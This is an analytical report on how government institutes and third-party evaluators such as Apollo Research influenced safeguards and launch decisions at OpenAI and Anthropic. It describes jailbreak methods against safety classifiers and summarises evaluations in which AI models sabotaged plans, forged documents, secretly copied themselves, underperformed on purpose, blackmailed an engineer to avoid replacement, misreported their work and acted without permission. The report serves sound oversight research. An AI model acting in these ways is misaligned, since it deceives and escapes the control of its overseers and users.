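Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes tested versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. This testing of safeguards was separate from Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4.

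The testers could use models with no, partial or full protection, which let them develop an attack on an undefended model and then adapt it to stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them details of the safeguards' design, records of known vulnerabilities and its specific rules on prohibited content. They could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a blocked attack had come closer to succeeding. The company and the institutes were in contact daily at critical stages.

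Anthropic listed five kinds of finding and its response to each.

| Kind of weakness | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| Misleading text that tricked the classifier itself | Patched the vulnerabilities |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to evade detection | Restructured the safeguard architecture |
| Ciphers and substituted characters that disguised harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised content |
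| Harmful text broken into pieces that seemed harmless | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| An automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

Only one of these led to a redesign. Anthropic wrote that it restructured the architecture to address the "underlying vulnerability class" instead of "simply patching this individual exploit". A patch stops a known attack and perhaps similar ones, but the redesign, if it worked, would also have protected against attacks the government testers had not yet built.

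This is the largest change in either company's 2025 account, but Anthropic did not describe the old design or the new one. It gave no before-and-after results and did not say which institute found the jailbreak. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description could help attackers. But Anthropic could have published how often the original attack succeeded against each design without explaining how the attack worked.

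The timing is also unclear, because Anthropic did not date each finding. Some testing came before deployment, but the redesign may have been finished before Claude Opus 4 launched, between the two launches, or after both. The redesign is good evidence that government testing can change a safeguard, but it doesn't show that testing changed either model before its release.

The institutes also influenced how Anthropic assessed its safeguards. Anthropic said they challenged its assumptions about what evidence it needed, how it monitored deployed models and how fast it could respond to problems, and identified places where its account of the threats might need more evidence. It named no document or decision that changed as a result.

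### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: repeated failures against cyber misuse

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. It drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, and it also worked over several turns when the model was acting as an agent. Expert red teamers took six hours to develop it.

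OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem. The institute reported the same jailbreak, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and The Decoder wrote that the institute could not verify the final safeguards.

Other outside red teamers attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in separate campaigns. OpenAI wrote that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks from those campaigns. OpenAI did not say this about UK AISI's jailbreak.

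A panel of outside cybersecurity advisers warned that GPT-5.5's safeguards might be strict enough to obstruct legitimate defensive work, such as checking whether a patch had fixed a vulnerability. OpenAI said it was using this feedback to decide which abilities to offer everyone and which to reserve for vetted defenders.

UK AISI tested the next version over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response to the institute's reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) says that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round up to that point, often developing them within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. They also seemed to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive cyber skills. This made them more serious, because a jailbreak that degrades the model's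 abilities is less useful to an attacker.

OpenAI wrote that, by launch, it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. That does not establish that every fix succeeded, and UK AISI expected further red teaming to uncover similar jailbreaks.

Four private organisations also attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI made a firmer claim about their work, saying it had mitigated all of their findings before launch. "Launch" here means the general release, since OpenAI's earlier card for the GPT-5.6 preview shows that safeguard testing was still under way during the preview.

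OpenAI published its clearest before-and-after result for a universal jailbreak that its own automated search found. It tested the jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. The attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks with the initial safeguards on, and on none after further changes. OpenAI gave no comparable figures for UK AISI's jailbreaks, although the same method might have shown how much the fixes helped.

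For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI again had four private organisations look for jailbreaks, and they found none that met its criteria for severity. OpenAI also reran previously reported cyber jailbreaks, which no longer produced successful exploits on its benchmark. UK AISI did not run this retest, and OpenAI did not say whether the institute's jailbreaks were included.

Anthropic also changed its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and it says CAISI tested both the old and new versions. The change was part of a wider dispute over the model's release.

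### What the institutes themselves confirmed

The UK AI Security Institute published a short statement on the 2025 collaborations on 13 September, a day after OpenAI and Anthropic posted about them. It confirmed that both companies had given it the in-depth access it needed, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The institute and the companies both vouch for the access, but only the companies have given details of the repairs.

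NIST's general endorsement of CAISI's work puts the CAISI cases at the weakest form of level 3.

| Case | When the fix came | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's seven universal attacks, ChatGPT Agent | Before launch | 2 |
| UK AISI's other reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards | May to August 2025, across two launches | 2 |
| Biosafety experts' high-risk submissions, ChatGPT Agent | Before launch, where OpenAI made a fix | 2 |
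| CAISI's two vulnerabilities, ChatGPT Agent | After launch | 3, weakest form |
| Government findings on Anthropic's classifiers | Before and after deployment, with no separate dates | 2; weakest form of 3 for CAISI's share |
| UK AISI's cyber jailbreak, GPT-5.5 | Before launch | 2 |
| UK AISI's cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 | Work under way before launch | 2 |
| Private testers' findings, GPT-5.6 | Before general release | 2 |

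The GPT-5.5 case could have reached level 3 if UK AISI had received a correctly configured version and confirmed that the updates stopped its attack.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of its testing, includes the institute's own figures on how hard safeguards are to break. The UK government published its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* on 18 December 2025.

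The institute compared two leading AI systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse. On the later one, the experts had to invent a new attack, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as much effort. The institute expected that a novice would need far longer.

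Both attacks still worked about equally well once the experts had them, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The 40-fold figure therefore measures how much longer the later system's safeguards delayed an expert, not a reduction in the dangerous information the expert could eventually extract. It also comes from a single pair of systems. If someone had published a jailbreak for the later system before the test, the expert might again have needed only minutes.

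UK AISI did not name the two systems or their developers, so readers can't match them to the repairs OpenAI and Anthropic described, or tell whether the later system had benefited from the institute's own testing. The comparison is independent evidence that some safeguards improved, but it doesn't raise any of the cases above to level 4.

The institute attributed the wider progress to new safety training, real-time monitoring, and greater effort by companies to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. Government testing contributes to that effort, as do the companies' own red teams and private testers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, institute researcher Xander Davies similarly attributed the improvement to targeted investment by companies rather than to more capable models. In the institute's data from a public attack competition, general capability explained only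 about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

OpenAI credited GPT-5.6's stronger safeguards partly to activation classifiers, which check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful output, and partly to better coverage of jailbreaks found through automated red teaming. UK AISI's reports may have helped too, but a company that invests heavily in safeguards might have made much of this progress without them.

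Progress was also uneven. UK AISI found that jailbreaks for biological misuse often took much more work than jailbreaks for other harmful requests to the same model. Some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available attacks. UK AISI broke the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in hours, which fits this pattern. Those times aren't directly comparable with the seven hours for biological misuse, because the domains differ and the GPT-5.6 testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels as they worked.

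By January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours red teaming Anthropic's classifier method without finding a universal jailbreak, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), although they still found narrower ones. Attackers' methods improve as well. On 17 February, the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

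## What happened when an evaluator advised against deploying a model?

In the 2025 safeguard tests, government institutes identified specific weaknesses for OpenAI and Anthropic to fix. Apollo Research went further that spring and advised Anthropic not to deploy a version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic continued training the model and released it on 22 May 2025. Apollo tested the finished version only after the launch.

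### The tests of an early checkpoint

Anthropic contracted Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment, according to the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo tested how willing and able an early checkpoint of Opus 4 was to deceive people and sabotage their plans.

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, published after the launch, describes the main set of tests. Apollo gives a model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and puts it in a simulated situation where deception would help it reach that goal. In the "strong goal nudge" setting, Apollo tells the model in the prompt that it must make sure to achieve its goal in the long term and that nothing else matters. In the "no nudge" setting, the prompt only states the goal. Apollo also tried one test, which checks whether a model answers questions badly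 on purpose, without giving the model a goal.

The early checkpoint used strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had studied. It schemed more proactively than earlier models and sometimes persisted in its deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. It could also underperform deliberately after reading that a high score would cause it to lose abilities or not be deployed.

The most extreme transcript involves a fictional company called AgriLife Industries. The model wrote a "legally binding" commitment to an animal-welfare strategy and added fake signatures from regulators and shareholders. It also drafted a false press release, made hidden copies of itself and wrote scripts that would restore its settings if someone removed them. Apollo thought the plan would probably have failed even in its simple test environment, because the model had set up one of the scripts incorrectly.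 The transcript is dated 29 April 2025, about three weeks before the launch, but Apollo generates believable dates for its scenarios, so this is only weak evidence of when the test took place.

The checkpoint was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Claude models were, and Apollo judged it "not sufficiently capable of causing catastrophic harms" through scheming. But it schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". These judgements are compatible because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe can still deceive its users.

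### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published Apollo's advice in its system card and agreed with much of the assessment. It had largely seen the same behaviour in its own tests, and it called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

Anthropic also gave reasons not to take Apollo's results at face value. The early checkpoint was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts. Anthropic had not yet addressed this problem when Apollo ran its tests, and believed it explained the findings "largely but not entirely".

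Anthropic also considered Apollo's scenarios artificial. Most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Some used toy names such as "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic concluded that the absolute level of risk was uncertain. This objection is weaker when applied to the comparison with earlier models, because unrealistic scenarios may inflate every model's rate of deception but don't explain why one model deceives much more than the others.

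### The missing training data

In Anthropic's own tests, when a system prompt told early checkpoints to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, they placed simulated orders for fentanyl and stolen identities and tried at length to find weapons-grade nuclear material. Given other system prompts, they gave advice on explosives and on terrorist attacks against infrastructure.

While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and, over multiple rounds, made several other kinds of changes to the model's alignment training. Fortune (2025) reported that the problem was largely mitigated after Anthropic restored the data, but Anthropic did not think the omission was the sole cause.

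The company tested the result with prompts that made Claude part of a deceptive product, such as a medical advice app that sold sham treatments. Early checkpoints complied almost every time, while the final model complied at the much lower rate of previous Claude models. In very rare cases, the final model still took the more extreme actions, usually only when given both a harmful system prompt and a long "prefill", text the user supplies as if the model had already written it.

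Other worrying behaviour remained. If the model believed it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue the escape, because Anthropic had added training against this only very late. In another test, the model could either accept being replaced or blackmail the engineer responsible. It blackmailed the engineer in 84% of attempts, even when told that its replacement was more capable and shared its values. Anthropic considered such behaviour rare and hard to produce outside extreme scenarios. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude 4 You*, wrote that none of these behaviours was "totally gone in the final model".

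Anthropic also released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse than it had used for any earlier model. It did so because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Apollo's advice did not prompt the decision.

### What the release does and does not establish

Anthropic released a later version with more safety training, not the checkpoint that Apollo had warned about, so it did not simply overrule its evaluator. It is harder to check whether Anthropic followed Apollo's advice about internal use. Anthropic mentions internal and external pilot use of the model in its system card, but not in connection with that advice.

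It is less clear that Apollo caused the change. Anthropic had largely seen the same problems itself and had an obvious reason to fix a model that would help plan terrorist attacks, so it might have done all the same training without Apollo. The advice may have added urgency or persuaded people inside the company, but Anthropic did not say so. It also did not say when it received Apollo's report or when it made its own fixes.

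The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, uses a stricter standard, looking for specific, proportionate changes that a company had publicly attributed to an outside finding. It found none for 154 of the 179 significant-risk findings it examined. For Opus 4, Anthropic described both the outside finding and the repair in detail but did not attribute the repair to Apollo.

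The release also does not show that Apollo would have approved the final model. Anthropic wrote that it had no results from the same tests on that version. It believed the model's behaviour in such scenarios was "now roughly in line with other deployed models", based partly on similar scenarios it had explored with its own automated auditing tool. The tool uses an AI agent to hold long simulated conversations with the model and draw out bad behaviour.

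Those audits are real evidence, and they covered a wide range of situations. But Anthropic had hired Apollo because its own tests might have blind spots, and it lost that protection when it mattered most by relying on its own scenarios to judge the final version. The early checkpoint's obedience to harmful prompts could also have hidden subtler problems, which an outsider would have noticed more easily once Anthropic had fixed the obedience.

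### The argument over a second test

Mowshowitz thought Apollo had been right to raise the alarm about the early checkpoint, but wanted to know how Apollo would assess the final one, and wrote that Anthropic seemed to owe Apollo another attempt. The same post quotes a harsher critic, Hardin, who compared Anthropic to a patient who gets a dangerously high blood-pressure reading and never has it rechecked.

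A reader made a similar point in a comment on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader called it a "strange choice" to commission the evaluation, receive that advice and then not bring Apollo back to evaluate the final model. The reader also thought that companies that neither admitted such risks nor tried to reduce them were behaving far worse.

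That second point matters because the public knew about Apollo's advice only because Anthropic published it, and harsh criticism could make the next company less willing to publish such advice. Arguably, a retest was also not essential before this launch, since Apollo did not expect the model to cause a catastrophe. Neither argument is evidence that a retest would have been impractical, and Anthropic did not explain in the card why it was not done.

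A proposal in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) would make such retests routine. A company would document how it responded to an evaluator's findings. The evaluator would then run a retest proportionate to the problem and check whether the fix had made anything related worse.

### Apollo's results on the released model

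Apollo eventually ran the same tests on the released model. With Anthropic's permission, it compared the results with those of the early checkpoint on seven tasks.

| Setting | Tasks on which the released model schemed less | Tasks on which it schemed more | All tasks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong goal nudge | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
| No nudge or no goal | 5 | 1 | Rate roughly halved |

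The drop without a nudge was statistically significant, and on four of the tests the released model did not measurably scheme. This is good evidence that the model had improved between the two versions. However, the released model still schemed without a nudge more often than any Claude Sonnet model Apollo had tested.

These results support only part of what Anthropic had inferred. "Other deployed models" could include other companies' models, but Opus 4 still schemed more than Anthropic's own Sonnet models. The results also fit poorly with Anthropic's explanation for the early findings. If obedience to system prompts had caused most of the scheming, fixing it might have been expected to help most with the most forceful prompts, but the improvement appeared with the least forceful ones. This may be because Apollo's prompts usually set a harmless goal and left the model to choose harmful means,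 so training the model not to follow openly harmful instructions may not have changed how it responded to them.

Apollo also reconsidered its advice and remained unsure whether it had been appropriate or overly cautious. The model had alarmed Apollo by scheming at high rates, doing so on almost every test even without a nudge, and producing transcripts more extreme than any Apollo had seen before. But Apollo had not known how Anthropic trained the model, which safety level it would fall under or what safeguards would apply. It also found it hard to predict behaviour in real use from simple simulations, some of which models had begun to recognise as tests.

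Apollo now described its advice as a "soft recommendation" against deploying the checkpoint before further investigation and safety training. The sentence in the system card contained no such condition. Apollo published a version that it thought would have been more accurate. In it, Apollo warned that everyday users would probably experience some deception, and recommended that Anthropic investigate the source of the scheming and train the model further before deploying it. A developer can act on this advice, whereas the original did not specify what would make the model acceptable. By then, Anthropic had done more training and traced part of the problem to the missing data, so it had partly met the revised recommendation.

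The case fits the evidence scale poorly. Apollo's published retest belongs at level 4, but even level 2 requires the developer to credit the evaluator's findings with the change, and Anthropic did not. The reduction in scheming is therefore much better documented than its cause.

### Later Claude models

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo and UK AISI checkpoints from late in its development. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* says the company found no significant differences between these checkpoints and the final model in the behaviour that it or the testers had studied. This narrows the gap that critics had complained about, although the assurance that the versions matched still came from Anthropic.

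Apollo's preliminary findings were much more favorable this time. The checkpoint used strategic deception in 0% of cases, compared with up to 12% on some tasks for other models. It schemed only in rare circumstances, under strong prompting. UK AISI found that it acted to preserve itself 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1.

Both testers also found that the model often remarked that it was being tested. In Apollo's tests it did so unambiguously 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some cases it behaved more honestly when it suspected a test, and Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the low deception rate. So an evaluator can test nearly the right version of a model and still be unsure how it will behave in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) argued that outside testers need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, to deal with this problem.

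UK AISI also tested a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.5 before release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Anthropic offered Apollo early access to Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, but Apollo gave no formal assessment.

No evaluator appears to have publicly advised against releasing a frontier model since the Opus 4 case. Some may have done so privately, since many need a developer's permission to publish. OpenAI halted the rollout of a model over safety concerns in September 2026, but the experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* discussed this as the company's own decision. One of them, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, welcomed the decision but argued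 that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

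## Have developers delayed or withheld launches because of outside findings?

No developer appears to have publicly attributed a voluntary delay to an external tester's finding. OpenAI and Anthropic have postponed, restricted or cancelled several launches and given safety as a reason. When they said who had raised the concern, it was their own staff.

| Release | Expected | What happened | Reason given | Source of the concern |
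|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | At its announcement, February 2019 | Released in stages to November 2019 | Possible misuse | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | No public date | Released March 2023 | Safety work, partly over fear of a race | OpenAI; no outside finding tied to the date |
| GPT-4o voice mode, first users | Late June 2024 | End of July 2024 | Refusals, user experience, infrastructure | Not stated |
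| OpenAI's open-weight model | June 2025, then mid-July | 5 August 2025 | A research result, then safety tests | No outside finding named |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No public date | Selected organisations only, from 7 April 2026 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Anthropic's internal tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | No public date | Limited group from 3 September 2026, wider release to follow | Possible "critical" cyber capability | OpenAI's internal tests |
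| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Cancelled | Deception and acting without permission | OpenAI's internal tests |

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version because of what the blog post *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026) calls "safety and security concerns". It released increasingly large versions over the following months, and the full model in November. Outside researchers studied the risk of misuse during that period, after OpenAI had already decided to hold the model back.

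GPT-4's wait of about seven months before release is harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote that the model "finished training" in August 2022, but it probably meant only the first and largest phase. It still had to train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which any version of the product would have needed. Because OpenAI had announced no launch date, outsiders can't tell how much of the wait was for this ordinary work and how much was for extra caution.

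The most direct outside evidence on timing came from the forecasters OpenAI consulted about the risk of a race between developers. OpenAI chose them for their record in forecasting competitions, and they did not test the model for dangerous abilities. They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce the risk of a race, but OpenAI published no recommendation from them on whether the wait would be worthwhile overall.

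Readers of the system card disagreed about whether the forecast affected the date. One complained that OpenAI had explained why quieter publicity might not help, but not why it rejected the longer delay. Another thought the card left unclear how much of the actual wait was due to the forecasters. OpenAI wrote that the risk of a race was one reason it had spent so long on safety work before the launch (six months in one version of the card, eight in another). This suggests that the worry slowed GPT-4 somewhat. But the forecasters were considering six more months beyond an existing plan, and OpenAI did not wait that long. It might have added a few weeks because of them, though it never said so.

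### The voice mode and the open-weight model

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice mode in May 2024 and planned to offer it to a small group of paying subscribers in late June. In a statement on 25 June, reprinted on 9to5Google (2024), it said it needed one more month. It was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", working on the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people in real time. The first subscribers got the feature at the end of July.

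Only one of those reasons concerns safety, and the infrastructure work alone might have required the month's delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant to address safety issues* mentions only safety in its headline, but its opening sentence gives equal weight to serving so many users.

Outside testing could have contributed to the delay. OpenAI's red teamers, who had discovered the voice imitation, worked until late June, so their last results arrived at about the time the company postponed the feature. But OpenAI did not mention any testers in its statement, and it later credited the red teamers with safeguards and tests but not with the delay.

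OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, later named gpt-oss, twice in the summer of 2025, for different reasons. The first delay, which was unrelated to safety, pushed back a planned June release. Chief executive Sam Altman attributed it to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*.

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model a second time in July 2025, about a week before the new launch date. Sam Altman said the team needed more time for safety testing and for a review of "high-risk areas", and he gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, gave a reason specific to open-weight models, saying, "This one can't be deprecated." A company can withdraw or patch a model that runs on its own servers,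 but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded, so a missed danger would be permanent.

OpenAI released the model on 5 August, a little over three weeks after Altman's announcement. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, according to Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025). Altman had said the company still had tests and reviews to do, so the delay seems more likely to have been for unfinished work than a response to a bad result. Outside assessors reviewed the method behind the model's risk tests, but OpenAI did not say their comments caused the delay.

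### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme, in which these organisations were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source systems.

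In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the restriction to what it had seen "in our testing". Mythos Preview could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's developers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. It could also write code to exploit flaws. Anthropic decided to let defenders use these abilities before attackers could.

The company's researchers published the evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, models tried to turn flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, on open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of a program's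 execution on ten fully patched targets, which Opus 4.6 never did.

Staff without security training also got results. Some asked the model in the evening to find a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. This suggests that general access would have helped people carry out attacks they couldn't have managed themselves.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, confirmed in May that the model's ability to develop exploits was "one of our primary motivations" for the limited release. Their greatest worry in internal testing was that the model could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack. They added that no public test of exploit writing had been hard enough to measure the model when Anthropic released it, so Anthropic had little outside material to compare its results with.

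Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction, and no rule would have stopped the company from deciding against it. Anthropic concluded under the framework that catastrophic risks remained low and, according to a footnote in the card, based its decision on other grounds.

### What outsiders added to the Mythos decision

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to examine risks from cyberattacks, loss of human control, weapons and manipulation. It wrote that it had "incorporated the results" into its overall risk assessment, but in that passage it did not name the groups or report any of their findings.

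Anthropic also hired security professionals to check the model's vulnerability reports before sending them to the people who maintain the software. Carlini and colleagues write that these reviewers gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Their ratings were outside evidence that the model's discoveries were serious. But Anthropic hired the reviewers to keep false alarms from reaching maintainers, and did not report asking them about the release.

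The most detailed government results came out after the announcement, in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. UK AISI tested whether the model could carry an attack through a whole network, a different skill from the ones Anthropic had emphasised. Taking over the institute's simulated company network requires 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

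UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because its test network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute advised organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems, but gave no advice on who should have the model.

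Willison (2026) wrote that the evaluation backed up Anthropic's claims. That is fair, since it made an existing decision more credible. UK AISI may have privately given Anthropic results before 7 April, which could have strengthened the case for restricting the model. Anthropic has not said that this happened, and its own tests were enough reason for the restriction.

Later outside results were similar. In May, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint that completed the company network simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University helped build, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of exploit on 21 of 41 known flaws, according to Cheng and colleagues. No other model achieved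 it on any of them under the same conditions. Anthropic ran its own models for this test, and the benchmark's creators checked the results.

### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve the model to everyone and had presented this shortage as a precaution. Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that this accusation had grown louder as the company struggled to keep its services running reliably. Anthropic replied that safety was its only motive.

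The best evidence for the sceptics is a draft post that Anthropic accidentally made public before it announced the restriction. In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to make the model much more efficient before any general release, according to The Information. Anthropic therefore had cost as a second reason to limit access, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety was the only consideration.

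But a shortage of computing power does not fully explain the restriction, since a company with only that problem could have charged a high price or opened a waiting list. Anthropic instead picked organisations that maintain important software and limited them to defensive work. It also said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

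How the restriction ended also fits the safety explanation. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class open to the public, with new protections against misuse. Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". If cost had been the only obstacle, Anthropic would not have needed those protections. But it may have reduced the cost in the same two months, so cost may also have been a reason for the restriction.

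Publicity is another possible motive. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is, and Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raises the cynics' question of why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. It finds the company's actions quite understandable but argues that the way Anthropic justified them gave cynics grounds for suspicion.

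Independent measurements make it unlikely that publicity was the only motive. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and concluded in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that Mythos Preview was a "major advance" in writing exploits. Other outside analysts were less impressed, according to Lee. Still, UK AISI and Epoch AI found a large enough jump to make the stated reason plausible, even if there was also a commercial benefit.

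### OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which a model might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI reached this view after internal evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this was the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyberattack risks. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for a similar reason four months earlier, but announced the restriction and the model together.

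OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations first, with wider access due within days. It restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. OpenAI had given no earlier launch date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

OpenAI did change its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. It reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The company credited this greater resistance to new training techniques and said that internal and external attacks had confirmed it. OpenAI also encrypted saved versions of the model, isolated them more strictly and required an alignment test before staff could use them, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

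Outside testers played a part in this case, but OpenAI's own staff found the problem that led the company to slow the release. The slower schedule left more time for testing. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* relays a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that government testers asked for no changes. External findings may have affected how OpenAI used the extra weeks, but there is no sign that they affected the length of the delay.

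### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it abandoned the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing, according to Zeff's (2026) Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

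Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) called the decision a delay in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. But Zeff reported that OpenAI would drop the model and focus on making future ones safer, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, also described the October launch as called off.

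On the same day, UK AISI published its report that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. This behaviour resembles OpenAI's second complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's staff already knew of the institute's work, and its findings may well have made them more alert to such behaviour. But the report concerned a different model, and Jain attributed the cancellation to the newer model's results on alignment tests.

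Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for what he called a "seemingly unilateral" decision. He also argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an outsider would have stopped the launch if OpenAI's managers had judged the same test results acceptable.

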